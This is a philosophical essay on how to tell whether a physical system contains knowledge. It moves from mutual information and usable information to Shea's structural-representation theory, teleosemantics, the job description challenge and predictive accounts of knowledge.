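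Under most ways of sorting a system's states, knowing the present state's category does not let us predict the next state's category. In the Game of Life, for example, knowing whether each row of the present grid has an odd or even number of live cells does not let us predict the same about the next grid.

Flint's revised definition measures the mutual information between the groups of a digital abstraction layer in some region and the detailed physical state of the whole system. It counts what is in memory cells, genes and synapses, and is meant to exclude the stray marks on the casing, which belong to no such layer. Flint thought it also solved the problem of self-knowledge, but a reader pointed out that the detailed state of a computer already determines which group it is in, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of the groups. Flint accepted the correction.

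Including the memory in the whole system also causes a broader problem for the definition. A memory filled with random digits by an internal source of noise would score as high as one that stores the object's position. The tester could avoid this only by comparing the memory with everything outside it, as in the original proposal.

A recorder such as a digital video camera is a counterexample even to the revised definition. It has a proper digital abstraction layer and at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that builds a model from the same images. If that computer then deletes the images and keeps only the model, its mutual information cannot rise and may fall. Flint thought it strange to call this a loss of knowledge.

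The reason is a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the stored images, Y some fact about the surroundings, and t(X) the result of any calculation on the images. Someone who has the images can do the calculation, so adding its result to the images cannot reduce their uncertainty about Y any further. Someone who has only the result has no more to go on than someone who has both. It follows that

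I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Dretske had already argued that recognition requires losing information. A program that recognises the letter A has to ignore its size, colour and angle, so that many different inputs give the same output. He would probably have said that the video camera carries a great deal of information without forming a belief. That is correct, but a useful summary and careless deletion both reduce mutual information, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

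### Noise, and a simpler starting point

Some readers thought Flint had given up on mutual information too quickly. One of them questioned whether the casing has much mutual information with the object. The marks depend on where the object is, but also on every other source of light and heat in the container. If you combine a binary message with a string of random binary digits, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree, the result has no mutual information with the message unless you also know something about the random string. If background noise scrambles the marks on the casing in this way, they may carry very little information about the object.

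How far this reply works depends on the noise. If a single unknown disturbance hides all the marks, as the random string hides the message, the information is missing. But if the noise in each mark is independent, the marks together may be very informative. Suppose that each of 100,000 marks agrees with one binary digit of the object's position 51 per cent of the time. A single mark carries less than 0.0003 bits, but the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion trials. A casing may contain far more than 100,000 marks. Another reader observed that the casing's information would disappear if we measured everything less precisely, whereas the memory's would not. This difference is real, but it depends on how finely someone can measure.

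Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, recommended accepting the odd verdicts. He proposed that, in the most basic sense, an object knows about something whenever the two have mutual information, and that more demanding kinds of knowledge can be built on this one. The next kind is know-how, an object's ability to take part successfully in some pattern. Even a screw "knows how" to fit a hole with the right thread. An object learns, relative to a goal, if its experiences tend to increase the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Mutual information is *accessible* for a goal if it helps the object achieve that goal. If something happens near a sleeping person and slightly rearranges a few of their cells, those cells carry information about the event, but the information is not accessible because it doesn't help the person do anything they are trying to do.

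Flint liked the simplicity of this but replied that we now need to say what a goal is. Another reader asked how the proposal differed from Flint's own method of starting with a simple definition and adding conditions when it fails. The two seem close. Demski's proposal makes it easier to say what the casing has, but most of what Flint wanted to know now depends on what "accessible" means.

### Counting the decoder

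Another approach considers the decoder as well as the map. A reader who replied to Flint argued that particles represent something only within an interpretative frame, but that we could look for the simplest frame in which they represent certain facts. One measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols.

Counting the decoder's length rules out an obvious cheat. A program with a chart of the coast written into it would print the chart whatever rock we gave it, but it would be no shorter than a program that printed the chart without a rock. Chloe Thompson, another of Flint's readers, proposed measuring exactly this saving. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces a fact x, and K(x|r) is the length when the program also has access to a region r, then the region's knowledge of x is

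K(x) − K(x|r).

The textbook does fairly well on this measure. A program that could read English and chemical notation would be long, but it could also read other books, and with this one it could produce instructions for a great many reactions. The measure also applies to facts that could not have been otherwise, because a law of chemistry takes some number of symbols to write down even if its entropy is zero.

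The rock is harder to exclude, because a short program could in principle simulate one possible history of the Earth after another, work out what each would have done to the rock, and print those that fit its present state. The program would take an impractically long time to run. Thompson withdrew the proposal on realising that it measured the length of the program, whereas the obstacle to using a trace may be the amount of computation required.

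Simplicity is not enough either. Flint gives the example of someone who carves the moon's position into a piece of wood every night. The carving is a very simple record, but a textbook on Newton's mechanics lets people do much more, even when it is stored as a complicated computer file.

Flint compared four sources of knowledge about chemistry: a textbook, the journal papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the laboratory equipment and materials that produced the data. The equipment would let you answer the most questions, including trivial ones such as how much a particular flask weighs. The textbook would let you answer the fewest, but you could answer questions such as how to make a certain molecule with much less work. So a measure of knowledge needs to account for the effort of finding answers as well as their number.

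### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, include effort in the definition of information. They begin with a reader who can use only a certain set of rules, V, to make predictions. Each rule f takes a record x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y, written f[x](y). The rule must also assign probabilities when there is no record, written f[∅](y).

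The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true answer. A reader who gave the right place a probability of 1/8 pays 3 bits, and a reader who was certain of it pays nothing. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

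Here E is the average over trials, and "inf" is the lowest value that the rules can reach or approach. *Usable information* is the amount by which the record lowers the penalty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the record, so usable information is never negative. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible rule.

Usable information can be less than mutual information. Suppose the eight places are numbered from 000 to 111, and a reader wants to know the first digit but can look at only one digit of the computer's memory. The computer has stored the second and third digits as they are, but in place of the first it has stored a 1 if the first two digits differ and a 0 if they are the same. The whole memory determines the first digit, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But each stored digit, taken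 alone, leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the reader has no usable information about it. If the computer now works out the first digit and stores it, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

Encryption makes the gap much larger. In public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message with a published key, but unscrambling it in a reasonable time requires a matching secret key. Suppose that in each trial the computer makes a new pair of keys, encrypts the object's position together with some random digits, and stores the result with the public key. It keeps the secret key elsewhere. Without the random digits, a reader could encrypt each of the eight places with the public key and see which result matched the record.

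If decryption always works, two places can never produce the same scrambled record under the same key. The record therefore determines the place, and the mutual information is the full 3 bits. With unlimited time, a reader could find the place by trying every place with every possible string of random digits. But let V contain only the rules that a program of practical size can carry out in a practical amount of time. If the encryption is secure, none of these rules does noticeably better than giving each place a probability of 1/8. The penalty is close to 3 bits with or without the record, so the usable information is close to 0. (Cryptographers have not proved that such schemes are secure. They assume that certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are too hard.)

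Each trial needs new keys because the definition uses the best rule in V, even if nobody could find it. If the keys never changed, V would include a short, fast program containing the secret key, and the usable information would be 3 bits.

Once someone with the secret key decrypts the record and stores the result, any reader who can read three digits has 3 bits of usable information. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. A reader with unlimited computation gains nothing from the stored result, because that reader could already do the calculation before predicting. A limited reader may not be able to, so doing the calculation in advance can make new predictions possible. The video camera is much less of a problem on this measure. A model of a household may have less mutual information with the household than the recordings that produced it, but give a reader with limited time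 much more usable information about how the household's members behave.

Xu and colleagues tried the measure on short videos of moving handwritten digits. When the motion followed fixed rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not reveal the order of the frames. When they limited the reader to one type of neural network for predicting images, usable information tended to fall, though irregularly, as the frames grew further apart. They could then recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. Researchers have since applied the idea to the internal states of neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network may encode a fact in such a complicated form that its states have high mutual information with the fact but little usable information about it.

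The measure also has a version for single cases, which partly answers Dretske's complaint about averages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this version can be negative, when a reader would have done better to ignore the record. In the example of the computer with the faulty camera, a reader might give the stored place a probability of 9/16 and each of the others 1/16. If the object is in the stored place, the penalty falls from 3 bits to about 0.83, a gain of 2.17 bits. If it is somewhere else, the penalty rises from 3 bits to 4, a loss of 1 bit. The average over all trials is the 0.78 bits found earlier.

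### Usable by whom?

A drawback of this measure is that usable information always depends on the choice of readers. The textbook has plenty for a chemistry student who reads English but very little for someone who doesn't. A cipher has a great deal for the owner of the key but none for an outsider.

Testers can also easily choose the wrong readers. Xu and colleagues looked at methods that train a network to remove sensitive facts, such as a person's gender, from the data it passes on. The training checks that a second network cannot recover the fact. On three datasets, these methods generally worked against the kind of network used in training but failed against other kinds. So testers who cannot find a fact in a system have learned only that the readers they tried cannot find it.

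Flint was reluctant to accept that knowledge depends on an interpreter. Flint imagined an object that aliens had inscribed with deep facts about the universe, in a way any intelligent species could decode, and asked whether there is really no objective difference between it and an ordinary rock from space.

Usable information can describe the difference between the inscription and the rock. Once we specify the readers, how much they can learn from an object is a matter of fact, just as it is a fact that a key fits some locks and not others. A very wide range of readers could learn a lot from the inscription with moderate effort, while only a reader with extraordinary instruments and computing power could learn much about distant events from the rock. But neither object contains a single amount of knowledge independent of its readers. Even for a particular reader, we can't tell from the amount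 whether the information would help with any decision.

For a closed system such as the shipping container, the natural choice of reader is whatever mechanism inside it responds to the region being tested. The computer's processor can read its memory, and nothing in the container reads the marks on the casing. This gives the result Flint wanted for the casing, but the tester now has to find out which parts of the system read which others. Flint had hoped for a test that did not presuppose any such structure.

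## Which resemblance a system uses or was built to have

Shea bases a theory of content on differences like the one between the computer's memory, which the processor reads, and its casing, which nothing reads. Countless relations among the parts of an object match relations among things in the world. In Shea's theory, a match contributes to content only if it explains how a system succeeds at a task.

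Shea compares the Survey of India's maps with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. Under some mapping or other, the pebbles already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The surveyors created a match between two particular relations, distance on a sheet of paper and distance on the ground. People easily respond to distances on paper, and distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

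### When a system exploits a correspondence

Shea calls a structural correspondence between a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among things in the world *exploitable* if it meets two conditions:

- later processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V;
- H and the things it connects matter to the system.

Processing is systematically sensitive to a relation if it responds the same way to every pair of vehicles that stands in that relation. If the relation comes in degrees, the response must vary with the degree in an orderly way. For example, if the relation is the delay between the firing of two brain cells, delays of one, two and three milliseconds must have systematically related effects.

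What matters to a system depends on what Shea calls its *task functions*. These are outcomes that the system brings about robustly, for instance from many different starting points, and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive or, for an artefact, deliberate design.

An exploitable correspondence fixes content only if it also explains how the system performs its task functions, and does so directly, not through some other correspondence. It is then called an *exploited correspondence*. Whenever two of the vehicles stand in relation V, they represent that the corresponding things stand in relation H.

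These conditions remove the freedom that Newman's objection relied on. Nothing in or around a heap of pebbles responds to whether two of them appear together on somebody's list. Shea also excludes relations that exist only because of the way a later process reacts. Suppose a machine looks up each symbol it receives in a table and turns a wheel by the amount listed. We could call one symbol "greater" than another if it turns the wheel further, and this relation might match some order in the world. But the machine looks up each symbol separately, and no relation among the symbols affects what it does. The psychologist Randy Gallistel would accept such a match, because he allows correspondences that exist only through a code for interpreting the symbols. Shea thinks this allows arbitrary relations to count again.

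### Place cells

Shea's main example comes from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, called *place cells*, fire mostly when the rat is in one particular place. As the rat explores, cells for nearby places come to activate one another, so the relation "tends to fire straight after" among the cells matches the relation "is close to" among the places. The cells' positions in the brain tissue do not form a map, since, as Artiga notes, neighbouring cells are no more likely than any other two to represent neighbouring places.

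Suppose a rat is resting at place A and has previously found food at place F. Activity can spread from the cell for A to the cell for F along either of two chains, one with a single cell in between and the other with three. Each link in a chain matches a short stretch of ground. If a later process picks the shorter chain and sends the rat through the matching places, the rat will take the shorter route. Shea supposes that rats choose routes roughly this way.

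This meets his conditions. Getting to F is a task function, because the rat can do it from many starting points and finding food there has reinforced the habit of going. The process that picks a chain responds to links between cells, and the corresponding distances between places matter to a hungry rat. If we added a false link between the cells for two distant places, the rat might set off the wrong way. If we moved the cells within the hippocampus but kept their connections, the rat would behave as before.

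The correspondence alone does not fix all of the content. The cell for A stands for A because it fires there when the rat is moving about, and the rat also needs some record of where the food was. But Shea points out that a cell could get its content from the links alone. If we gave a new cell connections to the others but no response to any place, it would stand for a place because of its position in the network. Similarly, an unlabelled point on a map stands for a spot on the ground because of its distance from the named towns.

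Some experimental evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, studied four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. In each trial, a rat first had to search for liquid chocolate in a well it could not predict. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next day. The rats took shorter and quicker paths to the home well, so they evidently remembered where it was. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was different every time, so each of those journeys home combined a start and a goal that the rat had not combined before.

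The experimenters recorded from 103 to 250 active cells in each session and used the cells' firing to work out where each rat was. They then applied the same method to brief bursts of activity while a rat was sitting still. Many of these bursts traced a path across the arena. Over eight sessions they found 2,028 such sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered 40 to 199 centimetres. When they shuffled the identities of the cells, or the places the cells responded to, sequences like these came up by chance no more than 2 per cent of the time.

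Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than anywhere else in the arena, and this endpoint changed when the home well moved. The time the rats had spent at the well did not explain the pattern. Sequences did not end especially often at the last unpredictable well, which was never the right place to go next. The sequences also lined up much better with the path a rat was about to take than with the path it had just taken, both in the first 19 trials and when the rat went somewhere other than home. The rats did not tend to face their next path beforehand, so the cells were not just responding to what lay in front of them.

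This is good evidence that the sequences predict where a rat will go, but it doesn't establish everything that Shea's account needs. The arena had no barriers, so the best route was always a straight line, and the experiment could not show whether rats compare chains of different lengths. Pfeiffer and Foster say it is unknown whether the sequences can reflect the best route around obstacles. They also recorded the sequences without altering them, and did not change the links between cells to see whether the rats' routes changed too. They cite earlier work in which electrically disrupting similar events in waking rats impaired working memory, which suggests that the events have some effect on behaviour. In *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), a review of Shea's book, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp asks when using a spatial correspondence amounts to having a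 map at all.

Shea also gives an example that doesn't involve space. Quentin Huys and colleagues had people move among six boxes by pressing a left or a right button, and each press won or lost them money. The volunteers had to learn by trial and error how the boxes were connected, and then made three to five choices in a row. Their choices fitted a model in which they worked out the total value of possible sequences before starting, though they tended to overlook good sequences that began with a large loss. To do this they had to use the relations among the boxes, not just a record of how well each button had paid in each box.

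### Matches that make no difference

Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar. Dances in similar directions indicate nectar in similar directions, so there is an obvious structural correspondence. But a bee flies off after taking in one dance and, on the standard description, does not compare it with another. The bees use what each dance indicates but not the relations between dances. Shea therefore denies that the dance is a structural representation, although he thinks it represents the direction of the nectar.

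Comparing a representational vehicle with its target may not be enough to tell whether a system exploits the match between them. Shea borrows Robert Cummins's example of a driverless car with a slotted card inside it. A pin sits in the slot and steers the wheels, so the car turns right where the slot lies to the right. As the car moves forward, gears on its rear axle pull the card past the pin. If the pin starts in the right position, the car follows a track whose bends match the slot. The match between distances on the card and distances on the track explains why the pin reaches each bend in the slot at the right moment.

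Suppose a second car constantly detects where it is on the track and moves the pin to the corresponding part of an identical card. This car could drive exactly like the first, but it would just be looking up a steering instruction for each position. The distances between positions on the card would no longer contribute to the steering. So after finding a matching structure inside a closed system, Flint's tester still has to learn how the mechanism works, or interfere with the structure and see what goes wrong.

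### What the frog's eye was selected to do

Shea's task functions usually depend on a system's past, because selection or learning must already have stabilised the outcome. *Teleosemantics* is the view that content depends on what a vehicle, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, was selected to do. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed versions of it in the 1980s, and Dretske adopted one in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*.

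The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it allows for mistakes. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for doing that. In the same way, a brain state could have the function of occurring when a cat is nearby, even if a large rat sometimes sets it off in the dark.

The usual example is a frog. Cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and when these cells fire, the frog snaps with its tongue. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies or other edible insects, and frogs that caught them left more offspring. A frog will also snap at a small pellet flicked past it. Most people would say the frog has made a mistake, and teleosemantics should explain what the mistake is.

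Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out how Dretske's later theory deals with such cases. Dretske had originally required a signal to make what it indicated certain. In the later theory, a state V indicates a condition T when T is more likely given V than it would otherwise be:

P(T | V) > P(T).

Suppose a fly is within reach 1 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when the cell fires. The cell's firing then indicates a fly, even though one firing in five is a false alarm. To represent flies, the cell must also have acquired its role in the system because it indicated them. Dretske relied mainly on learning to explain how a cell acquires such a role, but philosophers usually also accept natural selection and deliberate design. If the cell came to control the tongue because it indicated flies, then indicating flies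 is its function, and a false alarm is an error.

But the cell's firing also makes it more likely that there is food within reach, or just something small, dark and moving. In the frogs' original surroundings, these conditions nearly always occurred together. We can separate them by showing a frog a pellet, a poisonous fly, or a scrap of meat moving on a thread. If the content is "fly", the frog is right only about the poisonous fly. If it is "food", the frog is right only about the meat. If it is "small, dark, moving thing", the frog is right about all three, so its response to the pellet was not a mistake.

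Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether the state that makes a frog snap represents, say, food or something small, dark and moving, because every past snap that caught one also caught the other. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that these properties played different causal roles even when they occurred together. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state, here those that catch and digest the prey. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors because the things they caught were nourishing, so the content is "food". Karen Neander starts with the visual system that produces the state. It responds to size, darkness and movement and cannot detect nourishment, so she favours a content like "small, dark, moving thing". Papineau thinks that selection fixes contents precisely only in animals with separate beliefs and desires, so a frog's states may have no precise content.

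Each of these philosophers has a good reason to choose one part of the causal history, but the reasons don't show which part determines the content. The choice makes little difference in the pond, where all three contents are nearly always true together. It matters more when the surroundings change, as in a tank where someone keeps flicking pellets past the frog. The frog is then wrong every time on Millikan's view, but its visual system is as accurate as ever on Neander's. To decide whether an animal or a machine still knows anything in a new environment, we have to decide which part of its history to judge it by.

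### Swampman and Demski's version

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling molecules into an exact copy of a man. This *Swampman* walks out of the swamp, goes to the man's house and talks as the man would have. Since Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, teleosemantics seems to imply that none of his states has any content, even though they work exactly as the original man's did. Many people find this hard to believe.

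Papineau's answer, as Demski reports in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, is that teleosemantics is a scientific theory, like the theory that water is H₂O. Being able to imagine a different chemical that behaves just like water is no evidence against the theory about actual water. Likewise, teleosemantics has to account only for creatures that exist. This is a fair reply if we want to know what content is in animals, but it is less helpful to a tester who has just found an unfamiliar object and may have no idea how it came about.

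Demski had proposed mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge but later adopted a broad form of teleosemantics, in which selection need not be biological. On this view, a thing means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect, so a map is something optimised to match its territory. The chart is therefore about the coast, and not the other way round, because the crew kept changing the chart to fit the coast, even though the mutual information between them is the same in both directions. If a harbour authority dredged a channel to make the coast fit the chart, that would be a different kind of optimisation, and the chart would be working more like a plan.

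Demski's version also makes meaning fairly local, because the meaning of each mark depends on what its maker was trying to match. Demski imagines someone who has run out of paper and writes a love letter on a map. A theory that fixed content by the best overall fit between the marks and the territory would have trouble with this case, because the letter's words would count as a very inaccurate description of the territory.

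This version deals well with some of Flint's cases. Authors and editors choose the sentences of a chemistry textbook to fit the facts, so the sentences are about chemistry even where the facts could not have been otherwise and the mutual information is therefore zero. Nothing selected the marks on the orbiting rock for their fit with the Earth, so they have no meaning. But the theory only explains a representation's content. A careful crew's chart is about the sandbank because the crew tried to match it, but if a storm happens to make the chart correct, it is true only by luck.

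Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically optimised* if some past process optimised it. It is *structurally optimised* if the best way to predict its features is to suppose that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised, because we can predict a lot about them by assuming that they fit the world, but they aren't historically optimised when he first appears.

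Both readings have awkward results. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has probably formed the pattern "1+1=2" for an instant. On the historical reading the pattern means nothing, which seems right, but Demski concludes that on the structural reading we probably have to count it as meaningful, because the hypothesis of a purpose predicts that small patch of gas very well. Demski is willing to accept either reading. Even on the historical reading, Swampman's thoughts might soon acquire meaning, because his brain would start correcting them as soon as he looked around. Shea can give the same reply, since learning from feedback can stabilise new functions within a lifetime.

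Flint objected that this version of teleosemantics may only move the problem. To find out what people optimised the concept "thermodynamics" to refer to, we may have to study those people and their goals. We would then have to interpret their ideas by asking what optimised those ideas, and so on back to earlier minds. Another reader replied that some optimisation doesn't need a mind. Demski gives a chain for a large language model: a training procedure optimised the model, people optimised the procedure, and evolution optimised the people. Evolution has no ideas to interpret, so the chain can end there.

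This answers the charge of an infinite regress but leaves a serious practical difficulty. Two physically identical containers could differ in content because of their histories, and examining their present states would not reveal the difference. On the historical reading, Flint's tester needs to know about past events as well as the region, and some of those events may have happened far away.

### The job description challenge

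Even if history settles what a state is about, it may still be unclear why we should call the state a representation. Ramsey posed this problem in 2007 as the *job description challenge*. As Facchin explains, a representation must have content and must also do a certain job in the system that contains it. Theories such as Dretske's offer an account of content, but philosophers had said very little about the job. Ramsey's challenge is to describe features that are enough to make something function as a representation.

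People often try to meet the challenge by comparing brain states with familiar objects. A map is obviously a representation, so a brain state that does the same job probably is one too. But such a comparison can also count against calling a state a representation. If something works like a battery, we could say it represents how much longer the machine can run, but this would add nothing to the fact that it stores energy.

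A *detector* is a state that reliably occurs with some condition and triggers a response. Ramsey thinks detectors fail the challenge. One of Facchin's examples is the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, somebody is much more likely than usual to have pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this connection. The pin therefore meets Dretske's later conditions, but nobody thinks that a gun contains a representation of its trigger. The pin is a step between the trigger and the shot, and if we call every such step a representation, the word no longer explains anything. In a reply to reviewers of his book, Shea (2022) discusses a related objection from John Krakauer, who opposes positing representations where we don't seem to need them to explain behaviour.

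Paweł Gładziejewski tried to meet the challenge with four conditions, which he took from the way people use maps. A vehicle in a system represents a target if:

- the vehicle and the target have a similar structure;
- the system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target;
- the vehicle can be decoupled from the target;
- the system can detect errors in the vehicle.

Decoupling is weak when the target does not act on both the vehicle and the part of the system that uses it, and strong when the system has no causal contact with the target. A ship's chart meets all four conditions. Its marks have the same arrangement as the features of the coast, and the crew uses this to steer. They can plan a voyage while the ship is in another country. If the chart leads them onto a sandbank, they can work out that it was wrong.

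The orbiting rock fails the second condition because nothing acts on its marks. The recorder also fails it as long as it only stores data. But if an engineer connected the recorder to a motor, it might meet the condition without any change to the stored data. The four conditions therefore apply to the vehicle and its user together, not to the data alone.

### Whether detectors pass

Alex Morgan in 2014, and Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro in 2020, objected that detectors have structural similarities with their targets too. Facchin also argues that some detectors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions. If that is right, either those detectors are representations after all or the conditions don't describe what a representation does.

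In the thermostat, for example, the lengths of the metal strip follow the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski replied that the thermostat doesn't exploit this match. It would work just as well if the strip's lengths at 10, 15 and 20 degrees were in a jumbled order, as long as each temperature still produced its own length and each length caused the right response.

Facchin answers that the thermostat needs another match, one in time. Suppose the room warms from 15 to 20 degrees in ten minutes. If the strip goes from its 15-degree state to its 25-degree state in those ten minutes, the furnace will behave as if the room were too hot. So the strip's states must match the temperatures in order and timing. According to Facchin, this holds for every detector. Without this match, finding the detector in a particular state would not make any condition of the target more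 likely, so it would not be a detector.

A reviewer suggested litmus paper as a counterexample. Someone dips the paper in a liquid, takes it out and then dilutes the liquid, which changes the liquid's acidity but not the paper's colour. Facchin replied that the paper now indicates the wrong acidity, which is the sort of failure one would expect when the match in timing breaks down.

The argument shows that a working detector must have this match, but it is much less clear that the detector uses it. Nothing in the thermostat measures the ten minutes or compares the strip's present length with an earlier one. The furnace behaves wrongly because the strip is in the wrong state now, which we can explain without mentioning any relation between its states at different times. Shea's standard requires later processing to be sensitive to the relation itself. Facchin thinks the thermostat is sensitive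 to it because a change in the relation would make the thermostat fail. So Shea and Facchin seem to disagree about what it takes to use a relation.

### Five meanings of "use"

Artiga argues that the two sides have often talked past each other in this way. He gives five increasingly strict definitions of structural representation and finds mechanisms that meet each one. All five definitions start from the same formal correspondence but differ in how the system must relate to it.

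| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using the vehicles | A cell in a cricket that detects bats |
| It explains how the system succeeds by using the vehicles and the relation among them | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| In addition, some component responds to the relation | Brain cells that fire in step for features of one object |
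| In addition, the system performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | An animal comparing its view with a remembered one |
| In addition, the system can do this without current input from the target | A rat planning a route with place cells |

The cricket escapes because the "on" and "off" states of its cell match the presence and absence of a bat's ultrasound. This match is enough to meet the loosest definition, and Artiga thinks Morgan, Nirshberg, Shapiro and Facchin are probably right that detectors meet it.

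Artiga applies a test that Shea and others had suggested to find out whether the cricket also uses the relation between the states. If a better match between the relations makes success more likely, and a worse match less likely, that is evidence that the system uses the match. Suppose we inject the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on than when off, instead of 50 times, but the cell still switches on exactly when a bat is present. This changes the relation between the states, but the cricket escapes as often as before, so it uses the states and not the relation between them.

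Something that looks very much like a map can also fail the test. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One hypothesis is that this arrangement only saves energy by keeping connections short. If so, we could move some of the cells without changing what they respond to or where they send their signals, and the animal would see as well as before. On that hypothesis, the brain does not exploit the match between the layout of the cells and the visual field. It probably does exploit the match that place cells have, although they have no such layout.

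Bees that learn to connect a colour with nectar pass the test. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to look for pink. Another group lives near sunflowers and learns to look for yellow. The link in the first group's brains matches no lasting connection between colour and nectar, so these bees will have trouble finding food when the paint disappears. A bee's success therefore depends on a match between a relation in its brain and a relation in the world. But the mechanism might be just two connected detectors, so this definition still doesn't sharply separate representations from detectors.

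Shea's requirement is stricter because another component must respond to the relation. Artiga's example is a hypothesis about how the brain keeps track of which features belong together when someone sees a yellow circle and a green square. Cells for "yellow" and "round" may fire in step, and other cells may respond only when two signals arrive at the same time. In an experiment on a macaque, two cells fired in step when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, but not when two separate bars did. If the hypothesis is right, firing in step represents that two features belong to the same object.

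A system of this kind can express only one relation, but the fourth definition requires a richer set of operations. Some insects, fish and rodents find their way back to food by storing a snapshot of how the surroundings looked from there. They compare it with their present view and move to reduce the difference. Researchers have proposed several calculations that bees might use for this, including subtracting one average direction from another. The rat's place cells meet the strictest definition because they also work when the rat sits still, far from the places they stand for.

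### What the stricter definitions cost

The stricter definitions exclude the cricket's cell, but Artiga argues that this creates a problem. Many philosophers hold that a structural representation is a clear case of representation *because* it exploits a structural correspondence. The cricket's detector also exploits one in the loose sense, yet few people think it a clear case. The rat's brain differs most obviously from the cricket's in that it responds to relations, performs various operations and works without current input. Representing something absent is a typical use of representations, so that feature alone could explain why the rat's map seems such a good example. The correspondence may be necessary without being what makes the map a representation.

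Artiga also worries that the extra features may not belong together. A body clock, for example, can track the time of day for several days in the dark, without current input from its surroundings. Working without such input is one of the rat's more impressive abilities, but the body clock is otherwise a very simple detector. If the features often occur separately, a definition that requires all of them picks out a miscellaneous group of mechanisms rather than a natural kind that a science of the mind could study.

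These are serious problems for defining representation, but they matter less for Flint's question, which doesn't depend on how we define the word. Each feature gives a system an ability that another system may lack. A cricket that can only detect bats can't respond until one arrives, and a bee with the wrong link will keep visiting pink flowers for some time after the nectar has gone. A rat that can run through a sequence of places while sitting still can choose a route it has never taken.

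## Prediction as the mark of knowledge

On the predictive account, knowledge consists entirely of correct anticipation. A representation of a coast is knowledge to the extent that it leads someone to expect shallow water where the water is shallow. Planning also depends on anticipation, since a rat that plans a route while sitting still has to predict where each stretch of ground will take it.

### Replicas, models and anticipated experience

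In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), the American psychologist Clark Hull asked how one physical object can come to know how another behaves. He wanted an answer in terms of habits, without appealing to spirits.

An animal may often meet the same series of events: a twig snaps, the grass rustles and a fox attacks. At first, each event triggers its own reaction. But the animal also feels each reaction just before it makes the next one. After enough repetitions, that feeling can trigger the next reaction by itself, so a snap can set off the whole chain even if no rustle follows. Hull concluded that such an animal carries a kind of replica of this part of the world, and in that sense knows it.

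The replica can unfold faster than the events. If the last reaction in the chain is to run away, the animal may flee before the fox attacks. Hull defined foresight as a reaction to an event that may be coming but has not happened yet. He regarded reactions that only trigger the next one in the chain as a rudimentary form of thought. His example was a person who cannot say how they button a coat with one hand until the hand goes through the motions.

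Hull's animal can anticipate only a series it has already been through. Kenneth Craik's 1943 book *The Nature of Explanation* extended prediction to new cases. An engineer can find out whether a new bridge will hold by turning the design into numbers, calculating, and turning the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik thought an animal can similarly use a small-scale model in its nervous system to try out several actions before performing any of them. The model need not look like its target. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine was a set of pulleys and levers, but it combined several regular motions as the tides do. So Craik accepted that a model shares structure with its target, and he valued this structure for the predictions it makes possible.

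In his 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a rule for managing one's own beliefs. A belief "pays rent" if holding it leads you to expect some experiences and rule out others. If two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, but expect the same thing from a tape recorder left in the forest, they disagree only about the word "sound". A student who learns that some novelist is a "post-utopian" may repeat this in an exam without expecting anything in particular from the novels. Yudkowsky advises getting rid of beliefs like the student's.

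The predictive account matches ordinary judgment on two of Flint's cases, the orbiting rock and the recorder. Both contain a lot of information, but neither has knowledge because neither produces any expectations. To compare systems that do produce expectations, we need a way to measure how good those expectations are.

### The logarithmic score

Suppose a forecaster gives each possible outcome a probability, and outcome x then happens. The *logarithmic score* of the forecast is

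S = log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to x. This is the penalty from the definition of usable information with its sign reversed. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0, one who gave it a probability of 1/2 scores −1, and one who called it impossible scores minus infinity.

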